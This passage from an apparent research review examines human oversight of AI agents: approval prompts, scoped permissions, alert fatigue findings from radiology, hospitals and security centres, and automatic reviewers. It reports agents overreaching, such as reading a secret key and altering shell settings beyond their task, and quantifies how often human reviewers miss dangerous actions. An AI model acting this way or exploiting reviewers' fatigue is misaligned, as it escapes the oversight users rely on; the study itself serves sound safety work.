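| Overreach actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who answered every prompt (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, although that difference was not reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The second and third groups received nearly the same number of prompts, so comparing their escalation rates would not have shown the gap.

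The rules mostly postponed the decision, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked all the overreach without blocking any required action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule prompted participants about something they had said before the task that the assistant should never do, and they approved it in 24 of those cases.

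It is unclear why this group approved so many prompts. Selection may explain part of the difference, since "never" rules had already removed some actions that strict participants would have refused. But selection cannot explain why the group blocked a lower share of overreach overall, because the 40% includes what those rules blocked. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar in the original randomised sample.

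The approval rates don't measure how often people miss dangerous actions, because an action can overreach without being dangerous. A participant who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it, and everyone in the third group who was asked about a call to the airport approved it. But participants who were asked about every action still approved reading private messages 35% of the time. None of the messages or money belonged to the participants, who might decide differently about their own.

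### Permissions with a limited scope

A rule can also allow a limited set of actions and ask about the rest. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, a system that offers permissions with boundaries. When an agent wants to search a sales folder, for example, the user can allow all searches in that folder. If the agent later tries to search the whole home directory, ConLeash prompts the user again, whereas an ordinary "always allow" would let the search run without asking the user.

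Sixteen participants used both ConLeash and ordinary prompts, on different tasks. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of the agent's tool calls run because they fell within boundaries the participants had already approved. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond its instructions. After fixing a bug, for instance, it read a secret key and tried to change the user's shell settings. Li and colleagues do not report how often participants refused these steps. Their study shows that scoped permissions can remove routine prompts and still prompt the user when an agent crosses a boundary, but it does not show that people then answer correctly. Before the study, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully.

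New prompts could also be frequent. In 50 real sessions from six developers, Li and colleagues counted 291 boundary crossings among 1,435 tool calls, or about one in five. Many were probably harmless, such as an agent writing to a second project the developer was also working on.

Participants in the study also wrote limits in plain language, such as never sending a particular tax document to anyone. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48. The other three were too vague to translate into a rule, for example "don't touch my photos". Such a limit blocks the action without prompting the user again, so it still works when the user is tired. However, it covers only dangers the user anticipated.

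### What an escalation is worth

If people catch 13.6% of the dangerous actions they review, escalating every action still lets 86.4% of the dangerous ones through. A filter that escalates 80% of the dangerous actions would stop only about 11% of them. While people are the only barrier and catch so few dangerous actions, changing the escalation rate can make little difference to how many get through.

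The cost rule from the theory of escalation converts each detection rate into a threshold for asking. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier example, that the harm is 100 times as bad as one question and that no other requests are waiting.

| Human detection rate | Probability of danger above which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 100% (a perfect reviewer) | 1% |
| 45% (short description, Hossain and colleagues) | 2.2% |
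| 17% (Anthropic's testers, early in a session) | 5.9% |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers, average) | 7.4% |
| 5% (Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts) | 20% |

If an action has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the expected harm from letting it run equals the burden of asking the user five questions. Asking an average tester about the action would prevent harm equal to only about 0.7 of a question, which is less than the burden of asking. Blocking the action automatically is better than letting it run if a needless block is less of a burden than about five questions, as it often is when the agent can find another way to do the task.

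Hossain and colleagues' fourth screen, which was more informative, raised the detection rate from 45% to 76% but doubled the time per decision. If the burden of asking rises in proportion to time, the extra detail is worthwhile only when the probability of danger is above about 3.4%. A developer could therefore keep the detailed screen for requests such as sending a file outside the company, and use a sandbox or scoped permissions to avoid asking about routine ones. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether the user could undo the action, though none of these experiments tested that.

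Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense if users who expect such a change read the request more carefully than the testers did, but it is much less reassuring if the request comes after fifty other prompts in the same session.

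## Human-factors research on rare dangers and frequent false alarms

Anthropic's testers may have approved dangerous commands because such commands were rare, because their attention had drifted, or because they trusted the agent. The experiment could not separate these explanations. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied each for decades, mostly with X-ray images, cockpit alarms and instrument panels. They have also studied whether people stop heeding alarms that are often false.

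### People miss more of what they rarely find

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with displays that somewhat resembled luggage X-rays. Their volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff repeated the finding in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), with ten people who looked for tools among toys, birds and other objects. Wolfe describes another experiment, with guns and knives in X-rayed luggage, in the Scientific American article *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*.

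Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. In that session, all six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

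| Who searched, and for what | Missed when half the images had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, luggage-like displays (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner) | 7% | 30% (1% had a target) |
| Volunteers, guns and knives (Scientific American) | about 20% | about 40% (2%) |
| Volunteers, tools (Fleck and Mitroff) | 10% | 31% (2%) |
| Radiologists, cancers (Evans and colleagues) | 12% | 30% (about 1%) |

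The radiologists' two conditions differed in more than how rare cancer was. In the single session, they knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, yet they found more cancers in that session. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, also cite evidence of the effect in US airport screeners.

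When targets are rare, people become less willing to call a doubtful case a target, and they stop searching sooner. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the single session, a difference that could be chance. Under the standard signal detection model, if they had only become less willing to flag doubtful cases, the drop in false alarms from 27% to 20% would have come with a rise in misses from 12% to only about 17%. The radiologists may therefore also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, although 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

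Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often notice a rare target but have already answered. They gave another ten people a key that reversed their previous answer. This group missed 27% of the rare tools before corrections and 10% after, the same rate as when tools appeared in 10% of displays. Fleck and Mitroff did not expect this problem in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image, but the later mammogram study suggests that rare targets cause misses there too.

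An agent may run a command as soon as the user presses "Yes", so the user cannot take the answer back. A short delay before the command runs would be the closest equivalent to the correction key. It could help a user who notices the mistake a moment later, but not one who never read the command.

Any specific kind of danger is rarer than danger overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a baggage-screening game in which 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the gap. Even so, a user who has learned to watch for deletions may be poorly prepared for the first command that uploads a password.

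### Attention fades during a long watch

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial and report its occasional larger jumps. After 10 to 15 minutes they began to miss more jumps, which psychologists call a decline in vigilance. Their performance stopped declining after about half an hour. Short breaks restored it, and a second monitoring task made it worse. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman found a similar decline over 30 minutes.

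Mackworth's observers had to notice each jump as it happened. In medical screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays until the reader moves on. An approval prompt also waits for an answer, so it resembles screening more than Mackworth's clock. The clock is a better model for a user who has turned prompts off and watches the agent's output scroll past, ready to interrupt. Judging by Anthropic's logs, experienced users tend to move towards this kind of supervision, in which a lapse of a few seconds can matter.

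Mind wandering may nevertheless explain much of the prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of searches for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and there was some evidence that minds wandered more when targets were rare. Once the analysis accounted for mind wandering, prevalence did little more to predict misses.

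Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect, because their best models did only slightly better than the others and many earlier studies support this. They measured mind wandering without manipulating it, so boredom or low motivation could have caused both the wandering and the misses. If their explanation is right, breaks and more varied work should help people catch rare dangers as well as stay alert.

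### Trusting the automation too much

Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people flew a simulated aircraft and handled other tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures.

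Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues describe over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of undesired outcomes.

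People who approve an AI agent's actions usually have other tasks as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the same person pursues a goal, approves actions, checks the results and tries to foresee side effects. It cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A user may similarly approve a command because it is described as "Run the test suite", which works as long as the description is accurate.

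Mitchell and colleagues also apply Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" to agents: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. If the escalation rate falls because an automatic reviewer has taken over, users could therefore become less able to judge the few requests that still reach them. Their position paper draws largely on other kinds of automation and does not measure how many more dangerous actions these users would approve.

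### Responding to an alarm and relying on its silence

People can trust an alarm in two ways. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines *compliance* as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and *reliance* as the tendency to refrain from acting when there is no alert. A driver complies with a collision warning by braking when it sounds, and relies on it by looking at the radio because it is silent.

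A sensible person would base each response on a different probability:

Probability of danger after an alarm = precision

Probability of danger after silence = prevalence × miss rate ÷ share of actions not flagged

False alarms lower the chance that an alarm signals a real danger, so responding is less worthwhile. It is less safe to look away when there are more misses, because danger is then more likely when no alarm sounds. In the earlier comparison of two filters with the same escalation rate, a prompt signals a real danger 9% of the time under System A and 50% of the time under System B. Among the actions that run without a prompt, 1 in 9,900 is dangerous under System A and about 1 in 200 under System B. A user who knew these figures would take System B's prompts more seriously but also watch its agent more closely between prompts.

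Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people separate the two responses in this way. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a failure in half the trials. Three of the four groups had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure, and those students knew in advance which kind of mistake, if any, it would make.

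| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures announced, out of 40 | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms in 40 trials without a failure | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| True alarms that students acted on | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Response time after a true alarm | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses affected only reliance: students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms as quickly as those with a perfect aid, but they watched the gauge themselves, and when the aid wrongly stayed silent, they went along with it only 5% of the time. False alarms reduced reliance and also made students much slower to act on true alarms. Their joystick control suffered even while the aid was silent, which suggests they were checking the gauge unnecessarily.

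Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage trust more broadly than misses do, because people notice false alarms at once but may not notice a miss. Similarly, a user sees every needless prompt from an agent but may never learn that the agent has leaked a password. Users could therefore lose trust in System A and keep trusting System B, even though System B is more dangerous.

But the students rarely ignored a true alarm. They took longer to respond, apparently because they checked the gauge first. A slower answer to an approval prompt could be an improvement if the user spends the extra time reading. False alarms would do more harm if they taught users to press "Yes" without reading the prompt.

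Other experiments only partly agree. For *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked participants' eyes during simulated drone missions. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew participants' attention to the instruments the alarm was supposed to monitor, but the study was too small to support a strong conclusion. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots also complied less with alerts as false ones became more common, yet their performance on a flight-control task improved. Whether false alarms or misses do more harm overall therefore depends on the task.

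### A field test of the cry-wolf effect

The "cry wolf" effect occurs when people respond late, or not at all, to a true alarm because so many earlier ones were false. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined whether working controllers show this effect. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close together. The researchers used radar tracks from five facilities to determine whether each of 497 alerts was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how soon.

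Of the 497 alerts, 47% were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more true alerts or respond to them more slowly, and aircraft there came too close to each other no more often than elsewhere. Controllers often acted before an alert appeared because they had already seen the conflict developing.

This is strong evidence that frequent false alarms do not always make experts careless, but it is weaker evidence about how users respond to approval prompts. Controllers can find a conflict without the alert because they have a radar display and are trained to keep track of the traffic, whereas a user may know little about a command beyond what the prompt shows. Also, more than half of the controllers' alerts were true. If 1% of approval prompts concern a dangerous action, the other 99% are false alarms.

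Alerts in air traffic control can be much less precise than those in the field test. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route centres were nuisance alerts. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 47%. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system to be false. A cry-wolf study at a site like that would be a closer test of what happens with approval prompts.

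Airport security offers evidence that precision does matter. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) reports a comparison of three systems that detect explosives in cabin bags and mark them on the screener's image. How often screeners complied with an alarm depended on the probability that the bag contained explosives. CASRA recommends clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of alarms are correct, as would be the case for almost any approval prompt.

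### What fewer prompts and better precision can fix

A developer who wants people to miss fewer dangerous actions needs to know which of these problems they have.

| Reason for the miss | Effect of fewer prompts | Effect of better precision |
|---|---|---|
| Attention has faded | Helps if people get breaks or shorter periods of review | Helps indirectly, by removing needless prompts |
| False alarms have damaged trust | Helps only if the removed prompts were mostly false alarms | Helps directly |
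| The user trusts the agent too much | Little help; may make it worse | Little help; may make it worse |
| Dangerous actions are rare | No help if the dangerous share stays the same | Helps partly |

A filter's precision is the share of the reviewer's prompts that are dangerous, so raising it from 1% to 10% makes danger less rare for the reviewer. But people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment missed more targets at 10% prevalence than at 50%, and 50% precision is hard to reach. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the filter catches 90% of those, reaching 50% means flagging no more than about 9 harmless actions in every 10,000 actions.

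Automation can also make the remaining dangers rarer, and so make a human reviewer a weaker backup. Suppose 1% of actions are dangerous, and an automatic reviewer blocks 89% of those and almost nothing else. A person who then checks every allowed action would encounter a dangerous one only about once in 900 actions.

Wolfe writes in Scientific American that people have little voluntary control over the prevalence effect, even when they know the task is important. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed in the laboratory, including a forced delay before the answer and live feedback on which parts of the image a person had not examined. Video recording improved detection overall but did not reduce the effect, and studies of a second reader gave mixed results. These findings count against some obvious changes to approval prompts, such as disabling the "Yes" button for a few seconds.

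Adding known targets has worked better. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students did 250 ordinary searches, 10% of which contained a target. In another part of the session, they did 250 more ordinary searches plus 50 extra ones, either spread throughout or grouped halfway through. Many of the extra searches contained a target, and students learned afterwards whether one had been present. Students found more of the targets in the ordinary searches when the extra searches were included. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and that it extended mainly to targets resembling the added ones. Airport security already inserts artificial threats into X-ray images, chiefly to train and monitor screeners.

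For approval prompts, this remedy conflicts with the aim of asking less often. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a developer would have to add 100 harmless imitations of dangerous commands to raise the apparent share of dangerous prompts to 10%. Users would have to answer 10% more prompts and might still overlook dangers that the imitations did not resemble.

### How closely approval prompts resemble these tasks

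Reviewing approval prompts resembles the tasks in the prevalence studies in that dangerous items are rare, people decide at their own pace, and they seldom learn right away what they missed. But a radiologist searches a complicated image for a faint sign, while a prompt may show only a single line of text. When that line is clearly dangerous, as in Anthropic's test, a person who reads and understands it should need little searching to find the danger.

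Unlike most participants in these studies, an agent's user also has a motive to approve, because the user wants the task finished and a refusal delays their own work. A screener's job is to find threats, and a false alarm mostly delays someone else.

Also, not every approval prompt is an alarm. Most prompts in Claude Code's Manual mode depend only on the type of action, so they aren't warnings that users could learn to distrust. The research on compliance applies more directly to GitHub Copilot's assisted permissions, where a model has already approved the clearly safe requests. Users could reasonably treat those prompts as a sign that something needs checking, and false alarms could weaken that belief.

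Radiologists missed 30% of cancers when cancers were rare, whereas Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. Only the rarest items in the baggage game had a comparable miss rate, at 73%. Rarity probably explains part of the testers' result, but many of them may not have read the prompt.

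## Alert fatigue in hospitals and security operations centres

Doctors and security analysts respond to computer-generated warnings every working day, so studies of their responses show how trained people behave outside the laboratory. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug or that the dose is too high. The doctor can change the order or override the alert and proceed. Overriding an alert corresponds to pressing "Yes" on an approval prompt, so the override rate corresponds to the approval rate.

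### How often clinicians override alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians then checked patients' records against guidelines to decide whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

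Much of this variation is between types of alert. The table gives the lowest and highest figures that Poly and colleagues list for individual studies.

| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Typical reasons clinicians gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% | The patient has taken the drug before without a reaction |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% | The patient is changing from one drug to the other |
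| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% | The benefit outweighs the risk |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% | The doctor will monitor the patient or adjust the dose |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% | The patient has tolerated the drug before |

Allergy alerts show why clinicians are often right to override warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama received in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned a related drug. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert.

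Override rates can also vary by department. In one study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57% on general wards. A hospital's overall override rate therefore depends on its mix of alerts and departments, as well as on how carefully its staff read them.

### Right and wrong overrides

An override can mean that the alert was irrelevant or that the doctor ignored a relevant one. To tell these cases apart, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records behind 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department for *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022). The department's software shows an alert as text beside the order and does not require an answer.

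| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Reviewers could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert irrelevant to the patient | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Physicians overrode 355 of the 382 alerts (93%), and 340 of those overrides were justified. The other 15 overrides dismissed more than half (54%) of the 28 relevant alerts. Overall, physicians responded appropriately to 353 alerts. A physician who ignored every alert would have responded appropriately to 354, but would have missed all 28 relevant ones.

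Park and colleagues chose drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so these percentages do not describe the department's alerts in general. The reviewers also agreed only weakly on which responses were appropriate (0.28 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement).

Prescribers who override a smaller share of alerts can still be wrong much more often when they do. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) studied alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers at practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals overrode 78% of these alerts, and reviewers judged 204 (71%) of a sample of 289 overrides inappropriate. In Seoul, the override rate was higher, but only 4% of the overrides were wrong.

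Cho and colleagues also compared the 25 prescribers who overrode alerts most often with 10 who overrode them less often. The first group overrode 95% of their alerts and the second 79%, but the share of overrides that were appropriate was nearly the same, at 28% and 32%. The frequent overriders still made more inappropriate overrides, about 68 per 100 alerts compared with 54, because they overrode more alerts. The reasons prescribers selected were a poor guide to whether an override was appropriate. The most common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and reviewers accepted only about a third of those overrides.

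Alert logs can undercount overrides. Park and colleagues found that physicians often cancelled an order after an alert and then placed the same order again within 48 hours. The log had recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but at least 155 of those 182 were overrides. A log of approval prompts could mislead in the same way if a user refuses a command and a few minutes later allows the agent to run a nearly identical one.

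### Overload or desensitisation

People use "alert fatigue" for at least two different processes. One is overload, in which clinicians may receive too much information at once to pick out what matters. Another is desensitisation, in which they may respond less and less to an alert the longer they have known it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City.

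The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, while clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. The table shows how acceptance of reminders varied with each possible sign of overload, adjusted for the other signs unless stated otherwise.

| Possible sign of overload | Acceptance of reminders |
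|---|---|
| More reminders per visit | 30% lower for each additional reminder |
| More repeats for the same patient within a year | 10% lower for each increase of 5 percentage points |
| Patients with more illnesses | Lower, but no longer statistically significant after adjustment |
| More visits per year | No clear difference |
| More patients per year | No clear difference (without adjustment) |
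| More drug alerts per visit | 91% higher for each additional alert |

Busy clinicians were thus no more likely than others to dismiss reminders. Acceptance was lower when a visit produced more reminders and when the clinician had seen a larger share of them before. The last row is evidence against the overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suggest that patients who take many drugs may account for this result.

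Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccines, and patients seen late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small test, though, and none was a drug alert. They also cite another study in which doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

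Drug alerts resemble approval prompts more closely because they question something the user is about to do, but the results for them are much less clear. Acceptance was already below 1%, so it had little room to fall. Repeated alerts were associated with a similar drop in acceptance, but the association was not statistically significant after adjustment. The number of drug alerts per visit made no clear difference.

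Ancker and colleagues measured whether clinicians accepted alerts, but not whether accepting them was the right decision. A doctor who has already discussed a vaccine with a patient is right to dismiss a second reminder about it. Part of the decline in acceptance as alerts were repeated may therefore reflect good judgement rather than fatigue.

### How researchers measure alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews to find out how the field measures fatigue. Only one review gave a working definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported the override rate, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Only one reported the share of real problems for which the software gave no alert.

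Ray and colleagues define alert fatigue as the dismissal of alerts because they are excessive or irrelevant. They propose to measure it as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of *appropriate* responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. A high override rate alone would not establish alert fatigue. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the measure.

By this standard, the 97% approval rate in Claude Code is not evidence of fatigue. The fall in refusals during Anthropic's experiment with paid testers comes closer to meeting the standard, but there is no baseline for individual testers.

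Ray and colleagues also suggest checking whether people override some types of alert more than others. Fatigue is a more likely explanation if clinicians override every type at a similarly high rate than if they ignore one type in particular. At the Alabama hospital, the rates were similarly high: prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Masud and colleagues accept that habit may partly explain this. However, the same pattern could arise if nearly all the alerts were irrelevant, whatever the severity of the recorded reaction.

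### What removing alerts achieves

The obvious remedy is to remove alerts that nobody needs. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate can fall this much even if pharmacists read the remaining alerts no more carefully than before. For example, if they override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%.

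The Alabama data show that the number of alerts can also fall sharply with little change in the override rate. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had already taken the drug. Suppressing 70% would reduce the average number of alerts per patient from about 11 to about 3. But prescribers overrode 98.8% of the alerts that would remain, so the override rate would hardly change unless their behaviour did.

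Such a cut would also remove 718 alerts that prescribers had accepted, about two-thirds of that year's accepted alerts. Some of those acceptances may have been unnecessary, but others may have prevented a patient's reaction. Masud and colleagues did not test whether suppressing the alerts would be safe.

A hospital would have to track harm before and after cutting alerts, including among patients whose alerts it removed, to learn whether fewer alerts make patients safer. Five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined harm, but they compared appropriate with inappropriate overrides, not hospitals before and after a cut in alerts. Ray and colleagues warn that making alerts more specific could cause dangerous omissions. If doctors ignore drug interaction alerts because they underestimate the danger, explaining it more clearly may help more than making the alerts more specific.

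### Alarms in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Software checks activity against a set of rules and raises alarms, and analysts decide which alarms need action. In 2013, attackers used malware to steal customers' card data from the US retailer Target. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that Target's software had detected the malware and that its centre in Bangalore had escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that function off.

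Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the paper's title comes from one interviewee, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives".

Most of these were not errors by the software. Alahmadi and colleagues distinguish a false alarm, where no security-related event took place, from a *benign trigger*, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For example, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java, each of which sets off an alarm. Poorly written rules can also cause needless alarms. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name resembled the database command "drop table", and every sale raised an alarm about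 a database attack.

The interviews also suggest that who bears the blame affects how much analysts escalate. Analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks passed many doubtful alarms on to their customers, partly because they feared missing something. This protected the analysts from criticism but left the customers to sort the alarms.

Logs from a US supercomputing centre put numbers on these accounts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022. For the 14.4 million alerts since December 2020, they also worked out the causes:

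| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Attack that failed | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The 0.01% amounts to 1,114 alerts, but the analysts had fewer chances than that to catch an attack. A single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, so it probably accounts for nearly all of the 1,114. The first alert came only after the break-in, when the attacker began using the captured server to scan other machines. An analyst cut the server off about three and a half hours later.

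Fewer alerts would not have exposed every attack, because the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks during the four years. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether such gaps in coverage or overly general rules are the bigger problem. Tools that sort or group alerts reduce the workload, but they cannot detect an attack that triggered no alerts.

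The centre dealt with 45% of the later alerts automatically, mostly by blocking the network address responsible. About four in ten of these were benign triggers. The team of nine still had around 13,800 alerts a day to handle.

There is less evidence on how many alerts go uninvestigated. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a survey in which practitioners said false alarms let real threats slip through. But the survey came from Vectra, which sells threat-detection tools, and it records opinions rather than what happened to each alert.

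### What analysts catch when they have time

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 analysts on real alarms from their own centre. The analysts had 30 minutes for six cases, two of which were real threats, and could use their usual logs and database of company equipment. They were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), including 19 of the 24 that involved real threats (79%).

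Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. The analysts had an advantage over them because judging alarms was their main task, they could look up what a machine was for, and a third of their cases were real threats. These conditions would be hard to reproduce at the supercomputing centre. The analysts' six cases contained 24 alarms, which works out at 75 seconds each. At that pace, 13,800 alerts a day would take about 36 people eight hours to review.

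The analysts were much worse at explaining their answers, giving a valid explanation for only 22 of the 60 correct decisions. In one case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed an alarm about a developer's network traffic, but only one could say why the traffic was harmless. Some confirmed that they had judged by what felt normal. That works for familiar traffic, but it would also help an attacker who imitates it.

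### What carries over to approval prompts

Of these alert problems, low precision carries over most directly to AI agents. Many approval prompts are benign triggers, in which the rule works as written but the action is harmless. For example, an agent required to ask before running any shell command will also ask before running a safe one. More accurate matching would not prevent these prompts. The software needs context, such as whether a patient has taken a drug before or what a script contains. Doctors and analysts can often supply this context from what they know of the patient or the network. An agent's user may lack comparable knowledge, and so may do worse than a clinician whose alerts are just as imprecise.

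The findings on reminders suggest that developers should track the number of prompts per session and how many repeat an earlier request, as well as the share of actions escalated. Removing repeats seems unlikely to let many more mistakes through. In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient that year, so the repeats rarely changed the decision. The first answer therefore matters a great deal, even without a "don't ask again" option.

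Wrong approvals also tend to go unnoticed. In Seoul, three clinicians had to read patients' records to identify the 15 relevant alerts that physicians had wrongly overridden. At the supercomputing centre, investigations after an attack lasted 53 days on average. A user who never learns that an approval was wrong has no reason to read the next prompt more carefully.

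## Tests of automatic reviewers and of agents that decide when to ask

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automatic reviewer blocked dangerous commands as reliably late in a session as early on, whereas people got worse. Automatic reviewers also make mistakes, which developers measure by running a reviewer on actions they already know to be dangerous or harmless. The results depend heavily on which actions the developers choose and how readily the reviewer blocks them.

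### Two checks in Claude Code's reviewer

Claude Code's reviewer starts with a quick, cautious check in which a model answers only "yes" or "no" to whether to block an action. A "no" lets the action run. After a "yes", the model receives the same information again with instructions to reason carefully, and only this second check can block the action.

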